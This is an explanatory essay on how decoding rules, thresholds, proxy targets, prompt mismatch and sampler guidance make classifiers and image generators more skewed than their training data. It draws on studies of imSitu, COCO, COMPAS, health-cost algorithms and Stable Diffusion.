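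A temperature of 0.22 gives the same 2% as the original surgeon case, so the decision rule alone could account for all 28 points that the training data does not explain. In a real generator, though, other causes could produce the same figure. Accuracy rises and the share of women falls with each step down the table. The first row suits an editor who wants 100 pictures to illustrate the profession, while the last suits someone guessing the gender of the next surgeon they meet.

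Low temperature is one form of sharpening. Another is self-consistency, a common method for language models that draws several answers to a question and returns the most frequent one. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is an approximate way of finding the best guess. If the surgeon generator drew 11 pictures each time and returned one showing the majority gender, only 8% of the returned pictures would show women, even though each draw was faithful to the data.

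PULSE, the photo-sharpening tool that turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man, is a real example. In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) ran it on blurred pictures of cats and dogs, using an image model trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats. It reconstructed 80% of the cats as dogs but only 2% of the dogs as cats. At those rates, a batch of 20 cats and 80 dogs would come out as about 6 cats and 94 dogs. When they reversed the training proportions, 98% of the dogs came out as cats.

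Suppose that 80% of the pictures show dogs and 20% show cats, and that the blur is so heavy that a cat is at most twice as likely as a dog to produce any given picture. The probability that a picture shows a dog is then at least 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds. A program that maximises accuracy will therefore return a dog for every picture it receives.

Jalal and colleagues recommend posterior sampling, which draws at random from the images that could have produced the blurred one, in proportion to their probability. This keeps the share of cats at 20% but can produce more errors. If the blur removed all information about the species, posterior sampling would turn 16 of the 20 cats into dogs and 16 of the 80 dogs into cats, for 32 errors, while returning a dog every time would make only 20. The error rate would also still be much higher for cats (80%) than for dogs (20%). Jalal and colleagues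 prove that when one group is a majority and can be confused with others after blurring, no method can both preserve the proportions and give every group the same error rate.

### Other ways of scoring a guess

So far the best guess has been the one most often exactly right. A different penalty for errors can make a different guess the best. The general recipe, minimum Bayes risk, is to choose the output with the lowest expected loss:

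ŷ = the y′ that minimises Σ L(y, y′) × p(y | x)

Here L(y, y′) is the penalty for answering y′ when the truth is y, and the sum is over all possible values of y. Under 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the best answer is the mode, the most likely value. For numerical answers, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the standard results that the best answer is the median under absolute error, the size of the miss, and the mean under squared error.

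These can be three different numbers. In a hypothetical hospital, an operation takes 1 hour in 40% of cases, 2 hours in 25% and 6 hours in 35%, so the distribution has peaks at 1 hour and 6 hours.

| Guess | Exactly right | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (mode) | 40% | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 hours (median) | 25% | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| 3 hours (mean) | 0% | 2.1 | 5.0 |

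Each guess scores best in one column. No operation takes 3 hours, but 3 hours is the best guess under squared error because squaring penalizes a 5-hour miss heavily. Someone who mistook a list of such forecasts for a list of typical operations would badly misjudge how long the surgeons' operations take.

A forecaster with more knowledge can score worse than one with none if the score doesn't suit the forecast. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and compared a "statistician", who knew how the simulation worked and forecast the true mean, with a "pessimist", who always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lower squared error (5.07 versus 7.61), but the pessimist had the lower absolute error (0.96 versus 0.97). When the statistician forecast the median instead, which required no new knowledge, the statistician's absolute error fell to 0.86.

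With pictures and text, a loss function also has to define what counts as the same answer. Suppose 30% of the surgeon pictures show women in scrubs, 25% men in scrubs, 25% men in white coats and 20% men in suits. If only gender has to match, the best guess is a man. If clothing has to match too, the best guess is a woman in scrubs, and a model that always gives its best guess will show only women, so the best guess doesn't always favour the larger group. Bertsch and colleagues describe a similar effect in translation, where choosing outputs by BLEU, a score based on overlapping words, favours shorter sentences.

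### Prompts that leave the task open

"Name a surgeon" could be a request for any surgeon, a typical one, or the one the speaker most probably has in mind. Forecasters have long faced the same ambiguity. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed that people ask forecasters for a "best prediction" without defining "best", so some may report a mean and others a median or a mode. He recommends telling forecasters in advance how they will be scored or naming the quantity they should report.

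Small changes of wording can also switch the task for a language model. Wagner and Abend compare two prompts about the sentence opening "The keys to the cabinet". If the model is given the text to continue, it should write "are" about as often as people do. If it is asked which word is most likely to come next, it should always answer "are", provided that is the most frequent continuation. An earlier study had treated the difference between a model's probabilities under these two prompts as a flaw in the model. Wagner and Abend reply that the probabilities should differ, because the first task is distribution estimation and the second is prediction.

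They extend the argument to mode collapse, the loss of variety that researchers observe in language models after training on instructions and human feedback. They argue that a prompt phrased as a question sets a prediction task, for which mode collapse "may be optimal". This works for a question with one right answer but less well for "name a surgeon", because every surgeon's name is a right answer. The proof about the coin assumed a single true outcome. If a thousand names are all correct, a model that has learned them all gains no accuracy by repeating one.

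A model with uncertain knowledge has a reason to repeat itself. It may assign a 99% probability to a world-famous heart surgeon having been a surgeon, but only 80% to a less famous name. If each answer is scored separately for correctness, the famous name is the safer choice every time. A user who wants variety has to ask for it, and even this may not work. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), language models were told to answer "1" with a given probability. As that probability rose, they went almost in a single step from nearly never answering "1" to nearly always doing so.

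### Training data made of guesses and choices

The coin example becomes harder when the training text consists of predictions. Suppose 1,000 forecasters know that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and each writes a prediction for the next toss. Each wants to be right, so they all write "heads". A language model that learns this text perfectly and samples from it without sharpening will also say "heads" every time. It has no skew relative to its training data, but it overstates the coin's rate of heads by 40 percentage points. Raising the temperature won't make the model say "tails", because tails has a probability of zero, and zero to any positive power is still zero.

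The forecasters' task caused this skew, which reached the model through the data. When someone uses the model to simulate tosses, the skew is a distribution mismatch, because the data record the forecasters' calls rather than the results. Wagner and Abend point out that an instruction to predict can have the same effect on an ordinary language model, because the text that follows such instructions is usually people's predictions.

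Sharpening can also make a model better than the people who produced its data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model to continue records of online chess games by players rated no higher than 1000. The model saw moves and results but no ratings. At a temperature close to zero, it played at a rating of around 1500. They prove that, under their assumptions, plain random draws can't achieve this, because a model that reproduces the players' mix of moves scores the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the best player's score. Low temperature acts as a majority vote, which removes blunders that only a few players would make in a given position. However, a model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them.

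Sharpening removes what is rare in both the chess games and the surgeon pictures. This is a correction when the data are attempts at one right answer, but a distortion when they record real variety. An unusual move in a beginner's chess game is often a mistake, so removing it helps. Pictures of women surgeons aren't mistakes, and removing them makes the set less accurate as a portrait of the profession.

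We also can't always infer how a system will behave from the form of its answers. A classifier that returns one label per picture may not be choosing the most probable label. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained a classifier to sort small photographs into animals and objects, after changing the labels of 30% of the cats to "object". Since 70% of the cats still had the right label, a classifier that chose the most probable label would call every new cat an animal. Instead, theirs called roughly 30% of new cats objects, while its labels for other animals were largely unaffected. It had been trained until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and its answers across many pictures looked like random draws from p(y | x).

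### The objection that framing is only a mismatch

Someone could accept all this and still argue that mismatch is the only cause. Most generative models learn to estimate a distribution, but people then use them for prediction, so the skew would come from a mismatch between the training objective and the use. One could even describe the generator that shows only men as a perfect sampler from a different distribution, in which "man" has a probability of 1.

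The objective often does change during training. In Wagner and Abend's account of language models, the first stage estimates a distribution of text, while later stages can reward individual responses. But task framing also causes skew when the objective matches the use. Suppose developers train a program to guess a surgeon's gender with as few errors as possible, and a user wants exactly that. The cases have the same distribution in training and in use, 30% of the surgeons are women, and the program has only the word "surgeon" to go on. It will answer "man" every time, so its answers will understate the share of women by 30 percentage points even though neither the data nor the objective is mismatched.

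The right fix also depends on the cause. A developer who blames the data for a generator that shows no women might add pictures of women until they make up 45% of the surgeons. Under a best-guess rule, the outputs would still show no women, and at 51% they would show only women. Adding data can't make this rule return 30% women, but switching to random draws from the original data would. If 40% of real surgeons were women, those draws would still fall 10 points short, and the developer would have to correct the model's probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) notes that minimum Bayes risk decoding relies on the often unexamined assumption that the model's distribution is a good substitute for the true one.

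The two causes can still interact. Suppose 52% of real surgeons are women, but only 48% of the surgeons in the training pictures are. A generator that draws at random would show 4 percentage points too few women. Under the best-guess rule, it would show no women, while with matched data it would show only women. The 4-point mismatch changes the output by 100 percentage points, so a skew can't always be divided into one share from the data and another from the task.

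## Classifiers that skew although their data match

The program in the surgeon example had only one word as evidence, so its best guess was always a man. A classifier given a photograph has better evidence and will recognise most of the women. It defaults to the majority only when the photograph is ambiguous. This makes the skew smaller, but it can still appear when the training and test photographs come from the same distribution.

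### The cooking pictures

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model on imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with the activity and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but in only 16% of the new pictures that the model labelled as cooking. The gap between women and men grew from 34 percentage points to 68.

To measure such changes, they give each activity o and gender g a bias score:

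b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of pictures in which someone of gender g does o, and the sum covers both genders. For women and cooking, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.84. The mean bias amplification is the average change in score for the gender that was the majority for each activity in training. It was 5 percentage points across 212 activities, and 7.2 points across activities in which one gender had made up at least 70%. Men did 88% of the "tuning" in the training pictures and all of it in the predictions. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, though, so the average combines substantial changes in both directions.

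The model uses a best-guess rule, returning the combination of activity and person that it scores highest. Suppose it recognised gender in every clear picture and answered "woman" for every unclear one. If half of the pictures of male cooks were unclear, men's share of cooks would fall from 33% in the data to about 16% in the predictions, even if the model had learned nothing wrong. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether this happened.

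Their measure needs no correct labels for the new pictures because it assumes they have the same make-up as the training pictures. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) warns that a later measure of the same type mixes amplification with dataset shift when this assumption fails. A classifier that labelled every picture correctly would seem to amplify bias if the new pictures contained fewer male cooks.

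Zhao and colleagues propose changing how the trained model picks its answers, without retraining it. Their method adjusts a batch of predictions together, aiming to keep each activity's gender ratio within 5 percentage points of the training ratio. This cut the amplification on test pictures by about 40% and lowered accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

### A measure with a direction

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found three flaws in this measure. They reanalysed the 2017 model's predictions of the objects and the person's gender in COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes.

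The old measure treats an object as male-leaning if men appear in more than half of its pictures. Men appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens, but they make up about 71% of the people in the whole collection, so ovens are associated with women. The model put men with ovens 10 percentage points less often than the training data did. The old measure recorded this as a reduction in bias, although the model had strengthened the association between women and ovens.

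The measure also ignores every group whose share isn't above the cut-off, which matters once there are more than two groups. It also doesn't distinguish errors in predicting the object from errors in predicting the person's gender. For example, men were 70% of the people with keyboards in the training data but 83% in the predictions. The gender predictor caused the increase by labelling too many of the people with keyboards as men. The model found keyboards in pictures of men less often than it should have, so over-predicting keyboards for men doesn't explain the increase.

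Their replacement separates these two errors. For the effect of a group a on a task t,

Δ = P(model predicts t | a) − P(t is true | a)

The formula reverses the sign of Δ for any group and task that occur together less often than chance would produce, then averages over all pairs to get the amplification. Suppose 75% of the women and 25% of the men in a collection are painting, and a model finds painting in 90% of the women's pictures and 10% of the men's. Δ is +0.15 for women and −0.15 for men. Both changes exaggerate the existing pattern, so the amplification is 0.15. A second version of the formula measures how the task affects the predicted group.

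A model's share of positive predictions equals the true share, plus its false positives, minus its false negatives. Amplification in this direction therefore comes entirely from errors that don't cancel out, and a perfectly accurate model has none. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) uses this breakdown to analyse automated marking of pupils who are learning English. The gap between them and other pupils widens when the software gives undeserved high marks mostly to the other pupils and withholds deserved ones mostly from the learners.

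Wang and Russakovsky also noticed that the 2017 model labelled 75.6% of the people in COCO as men, when 71.2% were. They moved the gender predictor's threshold until the two shares matched. On the old measure, amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas the 2017 repair had only reduced it to 0.021. The scores and the training data stayed the same, so nearly all the amplification the 2017 study measured on this task depended on the choice of threshold.

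All such figures can depend on random choices made during training and on the baseline. Models that differ only in their random training choices can have almost the same accuracy but quite different amplification. Yet 25 of the 48 fairness papers that Wang and Russakovsky surveyed had no error bars. Wang and Russakovsky also had a language model fill in pronouns for people in various occupations, and scored the same outputs against three baselines. The score was 0.137 against equal shares of "he" and "she", 0.037 against Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training text, and −0.125 against American employment figures. Only the Wikipedia comparison comes close to measuring amplification of the training data, and its error bar extends almost to zero.

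### Best guesses and faulty learning

Neither of these studies shows how much of the skew a perfect learner would still produce. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) work this out for a simple case in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*. They consider only classes, not groups, and define amplification as the share of cases that a classifier puts in the majority class minus that class's true share.

In their model, the features of each class follow a bell curve, and the two curves have the same spread. If p is the share of the majority class and D is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations, the most accurate classifier possible has an amplification of

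1 − p − (1 − p) Φ(β + D/2) − p Φ(β − D/2), with β = −log(p / (1 − p)) / D

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. With a majority of 75%, the formula gives these results:

| Distance between classes (D) | Share put in the majority class | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.9% | 0.9 points |
| 2 | 78.6% | 3.6 points |
| 1 | 89.0% | 14.0 points |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 23.8 points |

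As the classes become harder to tell apart, the classifier relies less on the features and relatively more on how common each class is, until it almost always predicts the majority class. Any attempt to remove this skew lowers accuracy. When two classes are equally common, the skew is zero however far apart the classes are.

The learning algorithm itself can add skew. Gradient descent, the usual method of training, adjusts a model's weights in small steps that reduce its errors. Leino and colleagues found that when data are scarce, gradient descent gives too much weight to weakly informative features. If most of those features point to the same class, together they make the model overpredict it. The researchers created a dataset with two equally common classes, one strong feature for each, and 1,000 weak features that all pointed to the same class. The best possible classifier would have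 had no skew, but the trained one overpredicted the favoured class by 24 points.

Skew from imperfect learning, unlike skew from task framing, can be removed without losing accuracy, because it wasn't improving accuracy in the first place. A network that predicted which celebrities people had labelled "attractive" overpredicted one answer by 7.7 points. Removing the network's weak features cut this to 0.2 points and raised accuracy slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%. On a prostate dataset with nearly balanced classes, a similar fix cut the skew from 47 points to 10 and raised accuracy from 53% to 90%.

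Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) varied the conditions one at a time in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They turned standard image collections into yes/no problems and created two groups by inverting some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. In a typical setting, 20% of the "yes" pictures and 80% of the "no" pictures were inverted, so inversion predicted the answer fairly well even though it had nothing to do with what a picture showed. Training and test pictures came from the same distribution.

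The models amplified the association between inversion and answer at every intermediate strength, but not when the two were unrelated, because there was no association to amplify. Models that were too small and models that were very large both amplified it more than those in between. The setting that minimised amplification did not maximise accuracy, so developers may have to choose between the two.

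Amplification depended most on which signal was easier to recognise. Inversion is easier to recognise than a type of animal, for example, so the models relied on it early in training and amplification was high. Amplification then declined as the models learned to recognise the objects. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model had to detect inversion and the objects formed the groups, early training weakened the association instead. Stopping training early, which developers sometimes do to save money, can therefore leave a model at its most skewed. These results come from image tasks with two classes and two artificial groups.

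Later theory mostly supports this account. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a minority contributes little to the total error, each solution for the whole dataset has another solution close to it that ignores the minority. Training tends to approach this second solution first and then slows down, because too few errors remain to move it much further. In a test where about 3% of the pictures belonged to the minority, the two solutions' weights differed by 0.6%, yet moving from one to the other took 469 passes through the data. A normal training run lasts a few hundred passes, according to the paper.

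*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) shows that amplification can occur with two groups of equal size and no misleading associations. It measures amplification as the gap in error between the groups under one shared model, divided by the gap when each group has its own model. This differs from the measure behind the finding that balanced data leave nothing to amplify, so the two results need not conflict. A classifier could show no amplification on the test of Hall and colleagues but still show it on this one. Bachoc and colleagues still describe a general theory of amplification as largely open.

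### What the label stands for

A classifier can have almost no amplification and still treat groups very differently. COMPAS is a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of committing another crime. When Wang and Russakovsky applied their measure to its predictions, amplification by race was close to zero at nearly every threshold. But at all realistic thresholds, the two racial groups they compared differed greatly in how often people who didn't reoffend were marked as high-risk. The labels also came from arrest records, which depend on whom the police arrest as well as who commits crimes.

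*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS data increased the racial disparity in those data by 20.58%. Both results can be right because the 2021 test compared the tool's predictions with what defendants later did, whereas the new model learned to reproduce the tool's own division of defendants into high and low risk. A best-guess classifier trained on those categories can exaggerate the disparity in them even if the original scores did not exaggerate any.

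The difference between an arrest and a crime is an example of what *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls target variable bias. People want to know some outcome Y*, such as a patient's medical need, but the records contain only a proxy Y, such as the cost of that patient's care. Supervisors' reviews are a similar proxy for job performance. A model can predict Y perfectly and still be systematically wrong about Y*.

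*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case, a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted patients' future costs as a proxy for their health needs. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

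Suppose two patients are equally ill, and the hospital will spend $10,000 on one and $7,000 on the other. A program that forecasts both sums exactly and admits everyone above $8,000 will turn the second patient away, even though its training data are accurate and match the patients it is used on. The skew comes from predicting cost rather than illness. Historical inequality makes cost a poor measure of illness, but developers chose cost as the target, and a different target would have produced a different list of patients.

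Guerdan and colleagues note that a decision can change both an outcome and its proxy. Enrolling someone in a treatment programme may improve their health and raise their costs, so a model trained on costs would rate a patient who got better as sicker. Records also cover only what happened under the decision that was made, so a hospital can't observe how an enrolled patient would have done without the programme.

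### Where the cut-off falls

Even with a suitable target, someone has to decide what score is high enough. Imagine two groups of 100 people with these scores:

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 20 |

A threshold of 0.7 selects 30 people from A and 10 from B, so B makes up 25% of those selected. At 0.5, B's share is 40%, and at 0.3 it is 50%. If the scores are accurate probabilities, we would expect 54 people in A and 46 in B to have the outcome, so B's expected share of people with the outcome is 46%. None of these thresholds reproduces that share, even with accurate scores, because applying a threshold discards everything about a score except whether it is above or below the threshold.

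A classifier's scores can be skewed with almost no effect on its decisions. *Compared to What?* (2026) gave short biographies to Qwen3-32B, a language model, and asked for each person's profession. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. Near the threshold, that is roughly a drop from a 56% chance to 44%. But the scores varied so widely, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20 units, that hardly anyone was near the threshold and the answer almost never changed. An audit of the answers alone would have missed the shift, which could matter a great deal in a pool of closely matched candidates.

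### Language models as classifiers

To classify a text with a language model, a developer typically writes a prompt that ends in a question and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer as the next word. These probabilities depend on more than the text being classified.

The order of the options is one source of skew. Suppose a prompt offers "A) positive" and "B) negative", and the model favours the letter A by 3 to 2 whatever the text. If the text makes "negative" 55% likely, the weights are 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 for A and 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 for B, so the model answers "positive". With the options swapped, it answers "negative". Averaging the probabilities over both orders gives "negative" about 55% again, but takes twice the computation.

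A developer also frames the task by choosing label words, because some words are more common than others and one meaning can have several wordings that compete for the same probability. A model may give "true" a higher probability than "false" before it has read any input, just because "true" more often follows prompts of that kind. If a model gives "nurse" 0.30, "doctor" 0.25 and "physician" 0.20, a program that compares only "nurse" with "doctor" will choose "nurse", although "doctor" and "physician" together have a probability of 0.45.

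Contextual calibration, which a different Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, tries to subtract such preferences. "Calibration" here means adjusting the scores, and doesn't guarantee that a stated 80% comes true 80% of the time. The method has four steps:

1. Keep the prompt but replace the text with something empty of content, such as "N/A" or a blank.
2. Record the probability of each label, and average over several such inputs. Say the result is 0.7 for "true" and 0.3 for "false".
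3. For a real text, divide each label's probability by that average. If the model gives 0.6 and 0.4, this yields 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33.
4. Rescale so that the values add up to one, which gives 0.39 and 0.61, and choose the larger. The answer changes from "true" to "false".

Dividing by a prior and rescaling is the same operation as the correction for label shift, with equal class shares as the target. This correction makes sense if the 0.7 reflects a habit of wording, but if 70% of the statements are true, it can remove information the classifier should have used.

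Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Task Calibration*, address the shortcut familiar from tasks with a premise and a hypothesis, in which a model answers from one of the two texts alone. They tested for it by withholding one text. On a set of science questions, more than 90% of the wrong answers from a Mistral model matched what it said when it saw only the hypothesis. Their method runs the model on the premise alone, the hypothesis alone and both together, and picks the label with the highest value of

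p(y | both) × log [ p(y | both)² / ( p(y | premise) × p(y | hypothesis) ) ]

Suppose a model gives "follows" a probability of 0.6 when given both the premise and the hypothesis, 0.6 when given only the premise, and 0.9 when given only the hypothesis. The value for "follows" is 0.6 × log(0.36 / 0.54), or −0.24. The value for "doesn't follow" is 0.4 × log(0.16 / 0.04), or 0.55, so the answer changes to "doesn't follow". Adding the premise to the hypothesis lowered the probability of "follows", which suggests that the premise was evidence against that answer.

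They compared the methods on 13 datasets, without giving the models any worked examples. Averaging their scores, most of which are percentages of correct answers, gives:

| Model | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Task Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 60.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 57.3 | 52.6 | 67.1 |

Task Calibration improved on the uncorrected model in all 26 comparisons. Much of the average gain comes from one dataset, CB, where Phi-3-mini gained 45 points. Without CB, the average gains are 4.5 points for Mistral and 6.9 for Phi-3-mini. Contextual calibration made Phi-3-mini worse on most of the datasets, so correcting for a supposed preference can do more harm than leaving it uncorrected. Both models are small by current standards, and larger ones may rely less on half of the input. The scores measure correctness and not the mix of labels, so we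 can't tell from them how far either method reduced the skew.

### The dispute over data

Hooker argues in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* that a model does not merely reflect the bias in its dataset. She says that some design choices lead to more harm than others, and that recognising this gives developers remedies less burdensome than comprehensive data collection.

Defenders of the data view can reasonably reply that amplification depends on an existing correlation. In experiments by Hall and colleagues, it vanished when group and answer were unrelated in the data. The excess weight on weak features that Leino and colleagues found also shrinks as the training set grows. Some of the largest known disparities look like failures of data collection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the finding that commercial face classifiers got up to 34.7%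 of darker-skinned women wrong but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, and attributes the gap to training sets built from the faces that were easiest to find.

This reply shows that data are usually involved, but not that changing them is the right remedy. An association in the data may be accurate, as with the 30% of surgeons who are women, and removing it would create a mismatch. Leino and colleagues got a 24-point skew from perfectly balanced classes. If the lopsided weak features in their data also count as a data problem, then so does any behaviour a model learns, and the phrase no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. Developers also have to change data by trial and error because, as *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out, nobody can yet calculate which changes to a training set would give a model a desired distribution of outputs. By contrast, moving the threshold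 on the COCO gender predictor removed almost all the measured amplification without new data.

Hooker's position is weaker when the records don't include what people care about. If the health program's developers had recorded only costs, no threshold, training method or additional cost records could have made the program rank patients by illness. The developers needed a measure of illness to use as the target.

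## Image generators: mismatched prompts and the choice of sampler

People can change the make-up of an image generator's pictures without retraining it, even though it has no threshold to adjust. Users choose the prompt, and developers choose the sampler, the procedure that turns the trained model's estimates into a picture. Either choice can make the generator look far more skewed than its training data.

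### Sixty-two occupations

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied the effect of prompts in Stable Diffusion. They could compare its pictures with its training data because it was trained on LAION, which was public at the time. For each of 62 occupations, they used four prompts, asking for a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling and a photo of the person at work. They generated 500 pictures per occupation and prompt, or 124,000 in total, with each of versions 1.4 and 1.5. For comparison, they drew 500 random training pictures per occupation from those whose captions mentioned that occupation.

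To assign a gender to each picture, the researchers used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. They compared its scores for "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and dropped pictures that didn't show exactly one face or on which CLIP was less than 90% confident. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

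A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women made up 17.6% of the mechanics in the training sample, but only 1.6% of those that version 1.4 produced when prompted for a face. Their share was 32.4 percentage points below 50% in the training sample and 48.4 points below it in the generated images, so the amplification was 16 points. Amplification averaged 12.57 points over all occupations and prompts.

This comparison is flawed because T covers every caption that contains the word "mechanic", while G covers a single bare sentence about a mechanic. On average, 59.5% of the captions for an occupation stated the person's gender through a word, a pronoun or a first name. Others described clothes, surroundings or activities. Some occupation words also had different meanings in the captions and the generated images. Random captions with the word "president" included the president of a business association and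 a basketball team's president of operations, but the generator mostly drew heads of state, often American ones.

Seshadri and colleagues then kept the same generated pictures and changed only the training pictures used for comparison. In one comparison they removed captions that stated a gender. In another they replaced the random captions with nearest neighbours, the 500 captions for each occupation whose text was most similar to the prompt. They also combined the two methods.

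| Training captions used for comparison | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Random captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Nearest neighbours of the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Nearest neighbours that don't state a gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification in version 1.4 therefore came from comparing pictures made from one kind of text with pictures described by another.

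### Why captions mention some people's gender

Removing captions that state a gender matters because writers mention gender more often for some people than for others. They tend to leave out what readers will assume, such as that a banana is yellow. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the women mechanics but only 30% of the men.

If we apply those rates to 1,000 pictures of mechanics, of whom 176 are women, about 56 women and 577 men have captions that don't mention their gender. Women make up 9% of this group, about half their share of all the mechanics. A prompt for "a mechanic" resembles these captions more than it resembles "young female mechanic inspecting a car", so 9% is the fairer baseline. The amplification for the face prompt falls from 16 points to about 7 when measured against it. Across occupations, the smaller the share of women, the more often captions tended to mark someone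 as female (a correlation of −0.458).

This is covariate shift, with the text as the input. A generator could perfectly learn the distribution of images for both "female mechanic" and "mechanic" and still show a smaller share of women than the training collection contains when people type only "mechanic".

The matched comparison doesn't reduce the skew that users see. When prompted for the face of a mechanic, the generator still produces women only 1.6% of the time, although women made up 17.6% of the mechanics in its training pictures. But the comparison does change which remedy looks promising. Adding pictures captioned "female mechanic" would raise the share of women in the training data but might do little for a prompt without the word "female". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people type.

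### The remaining four points

The 4.35 points left after both corrections are an average, and the remainder varied widely between prompts. It was 1.11 points for the face prompt, 3.06 for the smiling prompt, 4.05 for the "at work" prompt and 8.72 for the portrait prompt. Only the last two were statistically distinguishable from zero.

Several things could explain the remaining 4.35 points. Even the nearest captions differ from the prompts. Stable Diffusion also encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, whose training data aren't public and may have introduced other associations. The generator may have learned its data imperfectly, and the researchers ran it at its default settings, which favour typical pictures. The study can't show how much each of these contributed.

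Using the training captions themselves as prompts also removed the mismatch, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure is low partly because, when a caption stated the person's gender, the generator followed it 98.41% of the time. For captions that didn't state gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Paraphrased captions gave almost the same results (0.69 overall and 2.49 for captions that didn't state gender), so the generator wasn't merely reproducing memorised pairs of captions and pictures.

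Seshadri and colleagues conclude that the model nearly mimics the biases in its data once the prompts match the training captions. This is a fair description of the results with those captions, but it doesn't show that the sampler is neutral. A caption can indicate a person's gender without stating it, for example by mentioning a beard. Suppose that 30 of 100 captions about surgeons clearly describe women and 70 clearly describe men. A sampler that always chose the likelier gender would return 30 women for these captions, but none if it were given only the word "surgeon" 100 times. Detailed captions are therefore a poor test of what a sampler does with short prompts, which leave gender much less certain.

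The averages also leave out every case in which the majority gender changed between training and generation. Surgeons, the subject of the earlier invented example, are one such case in the real data. Women made up 30.2% of the surgeons in the training sample, but version 1.4 showed 82.5% women for the face prompt, 15.6% for the portrait prompt, 67.6% for the smiling prompt and 82.5% for the "at work" prompt. Supervisors changed in the opposite direction, from 65.2% women in training to at most 18.3% in the generated pictures. Nine occupations switched under all four prompts. Excluding these reversals is reasonable, because the formula would record the surgeons' change from 30.2% to 82.5% as 12.7 points of amplification. But the published averages therefore describe only the occupations that fit the word "amplification". Seshadri and colleagues don't know why the majority gender switched in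 the excluded cases.

CLIP's labeling errors are unlikely to explain the large initial gap, because its labels matched the majority view of seven people on 98% of 200 pictures. The errors could matter more for remaining gaps of one or two points. So could the decision to drop unclear faces, if those faces belong more often to one gender. The labels record perceived gender in two categories. Both versions of the generator date from 2022, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison on a newer commercial generator unless its developer gives them access to the training data.

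### Guidance

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) kept trained diffusion models fixed and varied the sampler. Developers train a diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, by adding noise to pictures and having a neural network learn to estimate how to remove it. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. At each step the network provides a score, s(x), the direction in which to change the unfinished picture x to make it more probable.

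Most image generators use classifier-free guidance to make pictures follow the prompt more closely. In training, developers sometimes replace the caption with a blank, so that the network learns a score with a caption y and a score without one. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between them:

guided score = s(x | y) + w × [s(x | y) − s(x)]

The number w sets the guidance strength, and at w = 0 the sampler uses the ordinary score for the caption. Stronger guidance usually gives better-looking but less varied pictures.

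The formula also shows which pictures guidance favours. A score is the slope of the logarithm of a probability, so adding scores corresponds to multiplying probabilities. The guided score is the slope of the logarithm of

p(x | y) × [p(x | y) / p(x)]^w

A kind of picture therefore gains if it is more common under the caption than in the training data as a whole. In the invented collection, women appear in 40% of all pictures and 30% of surgeon pictures. The ratio in brackets is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 for women and 0.70 / 0.60 = 1.17 for men. Multiplying and rescaling gives these shares:

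| Guidance strength (w) | Women among the surgeons |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 6.5 | 2% |

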